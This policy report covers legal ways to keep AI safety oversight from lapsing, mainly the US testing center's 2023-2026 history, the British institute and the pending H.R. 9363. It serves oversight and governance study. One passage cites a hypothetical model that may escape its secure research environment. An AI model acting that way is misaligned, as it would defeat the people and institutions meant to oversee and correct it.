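# Legal and institutional mechanisms for keeping AI safety oversight capacity from lapsing

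## What oversight capacity is and how it can lapse

AI safety oversight is the work of testing advanced AI systems, responding when they cause or threaten serious harm, and supervising the companies that build them. Governments have done this work for only a few years. In November 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a technical office inside government that tests the most capable models. Five other jurisdictions had set up similar bodies by the time of a 2024 survey, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest). Much of this oversight depends on yearly budgets, voluntary agreements with companies, and executive decisions that a later government can reverse. Lawmakers and researchers have therefore proposed legal ways to keep it in place.

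Oversight capacity means the people, money, tools, access and legal authority needed to evaluate AI systems, respond to incidents and supervise developers. A lapse is a period in which a capacity that once existed no longer functions, whether or not the responsible body still legally exists. A continuity mandate is a legal duty to keep a capacity available at all times, rather than to perform a task once.

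### Evaluation, incident response and supervision

Evaluation means testing a model to learn what it can do and how it might cause harm. The US institute does this inside the Commerce Department. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. One task is to find out how far such a version would help someone make a chemical weapon. With the safeguards on, the model might refuse, and the testers would learn little about what it can do. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a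 standardized test of chemistry risk produced in partnership with the center.

Incident response begins when something has gone wrong or is about to. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagine a company whose new model may soon be able to break out of its secure research environment. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to contact. Someone in government has to take the call, recognize the danger in what the caller describes, reach the right departments and alert national security advisers. Wasil and colleagues propose a hotline with trained staff, a standing response unit, and regular drills to test these arrangements.

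Supervision means continuously monitoring a developer's conduct, whereas an evaluation examines a particular model. An inspector stationed inside a company might review its security records every week and interview its engineers. Wasil and colleagues base this idea on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

Government institutes do only part of this work. Developers test and monitor their own systems, and *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies. Outside evaluators, commercial and nonprofit, work largely on terms the developers set. The largest companies can limit these evaluators' access or do without them, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

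### What a body can keep while it loses something else

One part of oversight capacity can easily exist without the others, so a body with skilled staff may have very little legal authority. Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, whereas the European Union's AI Office regulates the whole EU market. The British institute also has no basis in legislation, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, and its scope has changed for political reasons. The institute has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so the software would remain available if the institute closed. But having the software would not give people the power to act on what they found with it.

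Access to models is a separate part of oversight capacity from expertise. In July 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a joint exercise of national institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record that Kenya ran any of the models itself. The exercise's leaders ran them and scored the results with their own instruments. Kenya had the expertise to design a test, but it is unclear from the documents whether it could have repeated the test alone.

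Independence, which is not part of the definition of capacity, is evaluators' freedom to choose their methods and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers. Adan and colleagues distinguish it from the ability to run tests and the ability to keep running them over the years, and call the three "not interchangeable". In the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, independence was never more than partial where African researchers designed the tests but others controlled the computing, funding or model access. It was high in the two projects where African researchers controlled both the test design and these resources. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge that the link follows partly from their definitions.

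Oversight also depends on influence, meaning whether anyone acts on the findings. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight that an organization actually achieves. A company may have enough reviewers and good monitoring tools but still skip the review because it costs too much or nobody bothers. A government team has the same problem when a developer is free to ignore its warnings.

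### How capacity lapses

The most obvious cause of a lapse is loss of funding. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for an independent body to detect loss of control over AI, favors philanthropy as the main source of funds but acknowledges that donors can withdraw faster than elections change governments. All twelve of the African projects relied on grants, computing credits or partnerships with an end date. One of them, IrokoBench, had to apply separately to five sources for its credits.

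Oversight capacity can also lapse when people leave. The US center's director resigned in July 2026 after three months (Reuters, *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*). A vacancy in the top post can leave nobody authorized to sign an agreement or approve a publication, even if every tester stays. Legal authority may end on a date set in the law or when a president revokes an order. Access can end less visibly, when a developer declines to share its next model or credits from a cloud provider run out.

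Suppression is harder to recognize, because evaluators may stop publishing for innocent reasons. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US center had stopped publishing its research, but evaluators who publish nothing may still brief officials in secret. Oversight requires that findings reach someone able to act on them, in the form the evaluators wrote them.

The remaining kind of lapse occurs when tests fail to keep up with the models, even if no staff leave and no budget falls. Sayash Kapoor, who researches AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own), gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the final booking is correct, so an agent could pass despite making a huge mistake along the way. Chan and colleagues describe how automated researchers can produce more code and experiments per hour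 than human researchers, so the need for review can grow while the number of reviewers stays the same.

A few practical questions help to tell whether a lapse has occurred.

| Kind of lapse | Test |
|---|---|
| Money stops | Can the body pay next month's salaries and computing bills from funds it already has? |
| Staff or leaders leave | Could the people now on the payroll repeat last year's hardest evaluation, and can one of them approve the result? |
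| Legal authority expires | Can the body's lawyer point to a provision, in force today, that permits the work? |
| Access ends | Did the team receive the newest model in time, and in the form that the test requires? |
| Findings are suppressed | Did someone with power to act receive the last finding unaltered? |
| Methods fall behind | Does the test catch a fault that someone has deliberately planted in a current system? |

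### The legal instruments, from weakest to strongest

Voluntary agreements are the easiest oversight arrangements to undo. By May 2026, all five major US developers had agreed to let the Commerce Department's center test models before release, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Participation was voluntary, and the center still lacked permanent legal standing. CNAS expects voluntary information-sharing to fall short as transparency becomes more costly for the companies.

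A contract binds both sides for its term, and a party that breaks it may owe compensation, but neither side has to renew it. How much protection it gives depends largely on its terms for withdrawal. Adan and colleagues count a research grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but a provider's computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control.

An executive order is a written directive from the US president, mostly to federal agencies. It can have the force of law, but *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes such orders as impermanent unless Congress acts. The president who issued an order can revoke it, and so can any successor. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists President Biden's 2023 order on AI as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy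 Development and Use*. The ranking is rough here because a president can sometimes drop an order more easily than an agency can leave a contract.

An appropriation rider is a policy provision that Congress attaches to a law granting money. A president alone cannot cancel it, but it usually expires on its own. *Regular Appropriations Acts* (Stiff, 2021) explains that courts presume such provisions change other law only for the fiscal year in question. Congress can overcome this presumption with explicit wording, such as "hereafter" (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

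Spending bills often include limitations, which forbid the use of money for a stated purpose. Under the procedural rules described in the Congressional Research Service's *Limitations in Appropriations Measures*, a limitation must be worded as a prohibition and must not impose new duties on an agency. Congress could thus bar an agency from spending money to close a testing team. Ordering the agency to keep the team staffed would go beyond a limitation, and members could object to it on procedural grounds.

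An ordinary statute lasts until Congress changes it, unless it sets its own end date. The president cannot repeal one alone, according to congressional researchers quoted in FAS's *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* Statutes are therefore the most durable of the five instruments, but in the United States a statute that creates a body does not usually fund it.

### Permission, money and expiry dates

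Congress normally funds a program in two steps. An authorization is a law that permits the program to exist, and often permits funding up to a stated sum, but does not provide the money. An appropriation is a law that provides the money, usually for one year. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that Congress may fund a program below the authorized level or not at all, even where the authorization specifies "not less than" a certain amount. The agency generally may not make up the difference with money that Congress gave it for something else. Its legal duties remain in force, so it can be required to do work that it has no money to pay for.

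If annual appropriations expire before Congress passes new ones or a temporary extension, the affected agencies enter what the Congressional Research Service calls a "funding gap".

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Such dates were once unusual. The federal budget director told Congress in 1965 that, excluding one-time projects, about 95 percent of programs had long-term or indefinite authorization at the end of the Second World War. Twenty years later, nearly a third of the budget depended on yearly renewal.

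The effect of a lapse depends on which provision expires. If only the authorization to fund a program expires, Congress can keep the program running by appropriating money anyway, because the new appropriation in effect carries its own authorization. If the sunset clause covers a legal power, such as a power to demand documents from AI companies, a larger budget will not by itself restore it.

### The duty to keep a capacity

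Preparedness laws often require something other than the capacity itself, such as a plan or a report. An agency can comply by writing the plan or sending the report on time, even if it lacks the capacity. A one-off deadline has no further effect once the agency meets it. Under a continuity mandate, by contrast, the agency is in breach on any day it lacks the capacity.

A legal instruction to maintain oversight capacity may not keep it from lapsing. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. But the order is subject to the availability of appropriations, creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, and lets developers decide whether to provide their models.

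A hypothetical case shows how little the weaker duties can protect oversight capacity. Suppose Congress creates a ten-person team to test new AI models for biological and cyber risks and authorizes $5 million a year for three years. The statute requires the responsible department to complete a first evaluation within 180 days, adopt a plan to keep the tests running, and report to Congress every year.

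In the first year, Congress appropriates the full $5 million. The team finishes its first evaluation on day 170, which permanently satisfies the deadline. It adopts a plan that names a deputy for each specialist, and it reports eight evaluations.

In the second year, Congress appropriates $2 million. Five people leave, including both biologists, whom the plan had named as each other's backups. One developer stops supplying versions of its models that lack safeguards. The remaining five staff revise the plan and accurately report that they completed two evaluations, neither of them biological.

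In the third year the appropriation is $200,000 and one administrator is left. She updates the plan and sends Congress a report that lists no evaluations. The department has no testing team, even though it has met every duty in the statute on time for three years.

If the statute had required the department to maintain at all times a team able to test new models for both risks, the department would have been in breach from the day the second biologist left. Congress could have made the duty more exact with a readiness standard, which sets how quickly the team must be able to act. It could also have added a condition of operation, which requires some activity, such as training a larger model, to stop or shrink while the capacity is missing. But without further provisions, the breach would not have increased the $2 million, and the department could not have moved money from another program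 to hire a biologist unless a law allowed the transfer.

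## The US federal testing center and its British counterpart, 2023 to 2026

The imaginary team in the last example lost its money and, soon after, its people. In contrast, Congress gave the real US testing center the same sum three years running, and its staff kept testing models. But over the same period, the White House forced out one director, restricted what the center could publish and became involved in running it. The British institute kept more of its standing, although its legal basis is no stronger.

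### An office without a statute

The Biden administration announced the US institute at an AI safety summit in Britain, and the Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. A wiki entry, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, puts its first budget, in March 2024, at $10 million. Congress passed no law creating the institute. When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, the Commerce Department could have closed it but chose to keep it.

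Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and a NIST leaflet from that month, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), already lists it under the new name. The department also made the center the main government contact for companies that wanted their models tested. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the center to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. But the center kept its Biden-era relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers, so the first renaming caused no visible lapse in testing.

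The center was renamed a second time, to CAISSI, because Trump ordered the executive branch in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes. No statute had fixed the center's name or duties, so neither renaming required a vote in Congress.

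### Directors and senior staff

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI and held the job for four days. The White House asked him to resign after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting summarized in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns about a week later.

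The Commerce Department confirmed to Axios that Fall resigned in July (*Scoop*, 2026). The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cites public reporting that the White House ousted both Burns and Fall (Khanna, 2026). There is good evidence that it ousted Burns, but the evidence about Fall is thin.

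Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the center's acting director while continuing to run NIST. In November the center still had no permanent head. This lapse in leadership was limited, because an acting director can approve an evaluation or sign an agreement. The center mainly lost a director's full attention, at a time when other officials were competing for its work.

Burns's removal may also have made it harder for the center to hire. Many of the people able to test the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them, and anyone considering a post now has reason to wonder whether ties to a former employer could get them removed within a week. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the center to recruit talented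 people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The number of technical staff who have left is much less clear. The Associated Press mentioned "departures" in November without giving names or numbers. The best-documented change concerns Paul Christiano, the center's former head of AI safety and a well-known researcher in alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He remains a senior technical adviser to the center but will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from every model evaluation, the center's main task. The center's output in July suggests that the remaining staff could still do evaluations, and this one case does not establish otherwise.

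### Agreements and access to models

On May 5, 2026, the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI said these were renegotiated versions of earlier partnerships and allowed testing in classified settings. The announcement then disappeared from the department's website. White House officials had told the center to take it down while they completed an executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

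The center seems to have kept its access despite the removal of the announcement, which did not cancel the underlying agreement. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the center's work who said it was still testing frontier models. The center also appears to have tested an Anthropic model shortly before the government blocked that model in June. In July, the center and the British institute compared a Chinese model with American models whose safeguards had been switched off. Testers normally need a developer's help to get models in that form, but the published assessment does not make clear which institute obtained them.

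Outsiders lost a way to check what the companies had promised. In August, the administration finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released the text. If a developer shared less with the government under the new framework than under the old agreements, neither Congress nor the public could easily have found out.

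### The halt to publication

The executive order of June 2, 2026 assigned its classified cyber testing to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. It left the NSA's director to decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order had assigned a new group to do what the center was already doing.

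One reason to keep some results secret is that an assessment explaining how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker do the same. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted this concern but asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's earlier work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid insecure models.

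During the halt, the center still published an assessment, on July 17, of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with openly downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It had finished the work on July 8, about three weeks after the model came out. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, roughly level overall with an OpenAI model from the previous December. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison.

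Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, only a week after its release. In one test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

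The two institutes acknowledged that the way Kimi K3 was hosted restricted them to a selection of cyber tests, that their estimate of its overall cyber ability rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and that the simulated network had no defenders. Still, a team that can test a model this way within a week of its release has kept much of its technical capacity.

Khanna complained in August that the center's latest assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the AI Action Plan had called for evaluations of both. Under the plan, the center was to publish these evaluations "as appropriate", so officials could withhold them without contradicting it. Both July assessments concerned Chinese models and mentioned American models only for comparison, and they did not show whether a new American model was safe to release.

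The Associated Press's November account of the halt is a little too broad. By then, NIST was seeking comments, until February 22, 2027, on the center's draft guidance for measuring uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as making a weapon. The center had also issued practices for responding to incidents during AI training and testing. These documents can help others run better tests, but they do not report how particular models performed. The center's public reporting of those results did lapse, at least for American models.

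Whether the findings still reached officials unaltered is a separate matter, and the public record does not settle it.

### Findings without influence

In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. A government might want its own testing center to inform such a decision. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the models' technical capabilities and met with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff and the Treasury secretary, in which the center's evaluations seem to have had little influence. The center also had only a marginal role in the decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

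The White House also named security officials, but not the center, in the section on AI threats of a national security memo in June. In July it launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across agencies. The participants included the Commerce Department but not the center.

The center never had legal authority over developers or other agencies, so this was not a lapse of legal authority. Its advice was already optional in 2024. Its influence depended on whether senior officials wanted to hear from it, and in 2026 several preferred to rely on the security agencies or one another.

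In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center, which would date their involvement to about April, the month of Burns's removal. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

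A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made. Some outsiders think the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that are awkward for the industry. No case of an altered finding has become public, but such a case would be hard to discover because an informal arrangement may leave no written record of who asked for a change.

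### Reconciling the money and staff figures

The center received an appropriation of $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. This kept the center open, but funding did not grow with the amount there was to test. Kratsios agreed in July that the center could use more money. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a House bill to put the center into law, thought it would eventually need close to $100 million a year.

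Sources disagree about how much more funding the British institute has than the American center. The Associated Press puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer reports almost six times as much money. In February 2026 the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, claimed it was ten times as much in a statement included in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office.

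Much of the difference comes from what each source counts as American funding. Besides its appropriation, the center has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. The loan is spread over two years, so Transformer adds half of it to the appropriation, for a total of about $15 million in 2026.

| Source | UK budget as a multiple of the US one | US figure used | UK figure implied |
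|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Almost 6 | About $15 million, with the loan | Just under $90 million |
| Associated Press | About 8 | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Software & Information Industry Association | 10 | Not stated; probably $10 million | About $100 million |

The implied British budgets, roughly $80 million to $100 million, differ less than the ratios do. Exchange rates, rounding and different budget years could explain much of the remaining difference. Without the loan, Transformer's figures would give a ratio of almost nine. The appropriation alone is the better base for judging continuity, because the loan covers only two years and the center may have to repay it.

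The staff figures are harder to reconcile. The trade group claimed that the British institute had ten times as many people as the center, whereas Transformer put it at "more than three times". Growth at the center is unlikely to explain the gap, since it would have had to triple its staff within a few months on a flat appropriation. The two sources may have counted contractors and borrowed staff differently, but neither explains its method. Transformer's figure seems safer, since the trade group was campaigning for a bill to strengthen the center and gave both of its ratios as a round ten.

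### The British institute

The British body began in 2023 as a government taskforce on advanced AI, with an initial £100 million, and its mandate has changed twice. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a longer-term body whose main job was to test models. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and criminal uses of AI. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

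Ministers made both changes without an act of Parliament. The second ended one line of the institute's work, a small lapse in itself, though the institute kept its money and most of its purpose. A minister could narrow the mandate again without legislation.

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. After Labour won, the government used the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, to say that it would seek to legislate. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the planned law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. The government then delayed the bill, and more than two years after the King's Speech, Parliament has not passed it. The institute still works through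 agreements that companies can leave.

The British institute has a much stronger position inside government than the American center. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director. Like the American center, the institute has thus had a temporary head, but one with close ties to the security services rather than a rivalry with them. According to Transformer, the institute also feeds its work into regulation and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre.

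When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, each company published a report on its models' capabilities and risks. Both reports listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. This is evidence that the British institute's findings reach people who can fix the problems. It is weaker evidence that the American center found nothing, because the center can test in classified settings and may have shared its results privately with officials or developers.

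The center and the British institute have an agreement to share research and testing, and their joint work on Kimi K3 continued after the order to stop publishing. This cooperation gives the center some protection, because the American order does not apply to the British institute. It is less useful for unreleased American models, because the British institute also needs the developers' permission to test them.

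### What the comparison can establish

An oversight body can keep functioning for years without a statute, as both the American and British bodies have done through a change of government and at least one change of name. The American case also shows that an appropriation can keep testers at work while other officials take away their director, much of their audience and their role in decisions. The center's budget reflected almost none of what happened to it in 2026.

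Neither the American center nor the British institute has a statute, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain why the two fared differently. Funding might explain some of the difference, since a larger institute can produce more findings that ministers and companies want. But the British government could also have funded its institute well because it already valued it.

The countries differ in other ways too. A British government usually commands a majority in Parliament and can protect an institute it likes without legislation. Most of the leading developers are American, so an American finding can threaten the plans of companies with influence in Washington. The Trump administration was also in open conflict with one of those developers, Burns's former employer. Transformer doubts that the United States could simply copy the British model, partly because the two governments work so differently.

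*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six AI governance arrangements including the British institute, warns that even six cases can reveal patterns but not causes. Two cases provide weaker evidence still. A more basic problem for assessing legal protection is that neither body has ever had a founding statute, so their history cannot show what one would have prevented. A statute might have given Burns a fixed term or required the center to publish its findings, but it might also have lacked such provisions, or officials might have found ways around them.

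## Laws that create an oversight body and assign it work

In 2025 and 2026, officials renamed the US testing center, removed a director and stopped most of its publications. The center had no founding statute to prevent these changes, and several members of Congress now want to pass one. A founding statute can create an office, place it in a department, list its duties and authorize funding. These provisions protect against different kinds of lapse, and a statute may include only some of them.

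The main argument for a statute is that it would let oversight work continue from one administration to the next. Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the leading House bill, said at a hearing before he introduced the bill that it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", MeriTalk reported. A testing team needs time to recruit specialists, build its tests and get access to unreleased models, and it could lose all of this if a new president started over. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed at the same hearing that Congress should put the center into law. But he wanted the center to concentrate on technical standards, whereas Obernolte called its evaluations of models essential. The duties listed in the statute would partly determine which work takes priority.

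### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, on June 18, 2026, with three other Republicans and one Democrat. The House Science Committee advanced it 29 to 0 a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill-tracking page from the American Institute of Physics. Members had first replaced the original text with the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The committee also adopted three additions, on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models work, and trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

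The bill has moved little since. None of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte suggested that day that Congress might combine the pieces of his AI package into one bill for a vote in December. In late November he still hoped to win House approval before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, according to the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). A bill that has not passed both houses by then dies and has to be reintroduced. The new House will have at least 259 Democrats and the new Senate 56, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and it is still unclear what the new majorities will do about AI.

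### What "shall establish" would prevent

Under the committee's text, the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish" a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST, no later than 60 days after the bill becomes law. If Congress had passed this clause in 2024, the department could not lawfully have closed the center when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Changing its name would also have required an act of Congress. (The drafters nearly gave it two names themselves: their entry for the table of contents still calls it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

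The protection is weaker than the word "shall" suggests, because the Secretary's duty to establish the center ends once it is established, and the bill contains no separate duty to maintain it at any particular strength. A court would probably infer from the director's continuing duties that the center must go on existing, but an office with a director and two assistants would meet that requirement. The bill also does not mention NIST's existing center, so that center's staff, tools and agreements with developers would carry over only if the department arranged it.

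The clause is better at fixing the center's place in government. The Secretary could not transfer the center out of NIST without new legislation, although the bill invites a study of whether to move it elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it an agency there. The clause would not necessarily have stopped the plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, because the center itself would have stayed in NIST.

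### The director

The Secretary would have to appoint a qualified director within three months of enactment. The deadline applies only to the first appointment, so the department would have complied even if the director lost the job days later.

The clause would only prevent a Secretary from creating the center and never choosing anyone to run it. It sets no fixed term and no limit on the reasons for dismissal, so it would not have protected Collin Burns, who lasted four days. It also would not have required the department to find a permanent successor to Chris Fall.

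### The list of duties

The director would have several continuing duties. The center would evaluate security measures for AI systems, including protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and model theft. It would assess systems developed in the United States and in countries that US law treats as foreign adversaries. It would also help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards, check whether companies were adopting them, and compare American and foreign progress.

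These duties would restrict a future administration in a way that nothing does today. It would need to change the law if it wanted the center to write standards and stop testing models, or to test only Chinese models. The center would not have to publish its results on American models, however.

The bill does not specify how many evaluations the center must do, how soon after a model's release it must do them, or which dangers they must cover. It contains no readiness standard, such as a requirement to test a new model for biological risks within two weeks. One thorough evaluation of an American model each year would arguably satisfy the bill, so the duties protect the kind of work the center does much better than the amount.

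Most of the duties also depend on the definition of "covered" AI systems, which the center would evaluate. The bill would give the center's leaders 180 days to publish that definition, in coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the cybersecurity agency CISA. A flexible definition makes sense, because any technical threshold Congress wrote in 2027 could soon be out of date. But a narrow definition could shrink the center's work without any change in the statute.

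### Access to models and to meetings

The director would have to set up a process for developers to sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified testing. The center already has such agreements, but the clause would stop a future Secretary from abolishing the process and give the testing a firm legal basis. Developers could still decline to sign, withhold their newest models or leave an agreement.

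In November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a compulsory alternative, the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before releasing them. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible extension of another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a shortage of testers could mean that a release is delayed without the review being completed. The bill mainly addresses the government's legal access to models rather than its capacity to review them.

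H.R. 9363 has stronger provisions on access to the rest of government. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This clause addresses the center's loss of influence in 2026 more directly than any other in the bill. White House lawyers might still argue that Gold Eagle, the software vulnerability program that left the center out, was a cybersecurity operation and had nothing to do with AI policy. The clause also would not require anyone to follow the center's advice.

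### Publication

The director "may" publish the center's evaluations, as the director "determines appropriate". Because the choice is the director's, a White House official who ordered the center to stop publishing could not claim to be applying the statute. But the director works for the Secretary of Commerce, who could give the same order or replace the director, so the clause would probably not have prevented the halt of June 2026.

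The *AI Security and Innovation Act*, as Obernolte introduced it, required the center to publish the standards and guidelines it helped to develop. The committee's substitute dropped that duty but added an integrity clause, which requires the center's publications to go through NIST's internal review procedures. A researcher could point to those procedures if an official wanted to soften their findings. But the procedures apply only as far as the director finds them "practicable and appropriate", and they do not cover findings that the center never publishes.

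Congress would at least receive an annual report from the Secretary on the center's budget, its goals and any staffing gaps that affected its work. This would help expose a gradual lapse, in which an office still exists but has lost its specialists. However, the Secretary reporting the gaps might also have caused them.

### Experts and their pay

The Secretary could hire scientists and engineers outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. This would help the center compete with AI companies for staff, but only for a few positions, because the Secretary could appoint "not more than 15 personnel under this subsection". The subsection also covers the center's ordinary employees, so a strict reader could take 15 as the limit for the whole staff. Obernolte and the committee treated it as a limit on technical experts only, which is surely what they meant,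 but a future Secretary who wanted a small center might prefer the stricter reading.

Even 15 is a tight limit if the center must test for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An equal split would give each field three specially paid experts and leave none for agents or for automated AI research, which the committee added to the center's work. Obernolte offered an amendment to lift the cap and then withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew the right number, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

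### No regulatory power

The bill gives the director no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. The center would need consent to publish information a developer shares with it, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activity.

This restriction may make a developer more willing to hand over a model with its safeguards removed, because the results cannot become the basis for a penalty. But it can also severely limit the government's response to a dangerous finding. If the center used a developer's confidential material to discover that a new model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, it could tell the developer and warn the National Security Council, but it could not order the company to delay the release. The restriction might also prevent another agency from using the material to order the delay.

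### The money and the end date

The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in total. The yearly amount is twice the center's 2026 appropriation and would signal support for a larger center, but an authorization alone would not have prevented the flat budgets of the past three years.

The whole section would expire five years after enactment, which does not match the authorization. The table shows the result if the president signed the bill on January 2, 2027, the day before the current Congress ends.

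| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| First fiscal year with authorized money begins | October 1, 2026 |
| Deadline to establish the center | March 3, 2027 |
| Deadline to appoint a director | April 2, 2027 |
| Deadline to define covered AI systems | July 1, 2027 |
| Last fiscal year with authorized money begins | October 1, 2031 |
| Section ends | January 2, 2032 |
| Last fiscal year with authorized money ends | September 30, 2032 |

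The section would therefore end about three months into the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money, and the authorization, as part of the section, would end with it. The section and that fiscal year would end together only if the president signed the bill at the end of September 2027.

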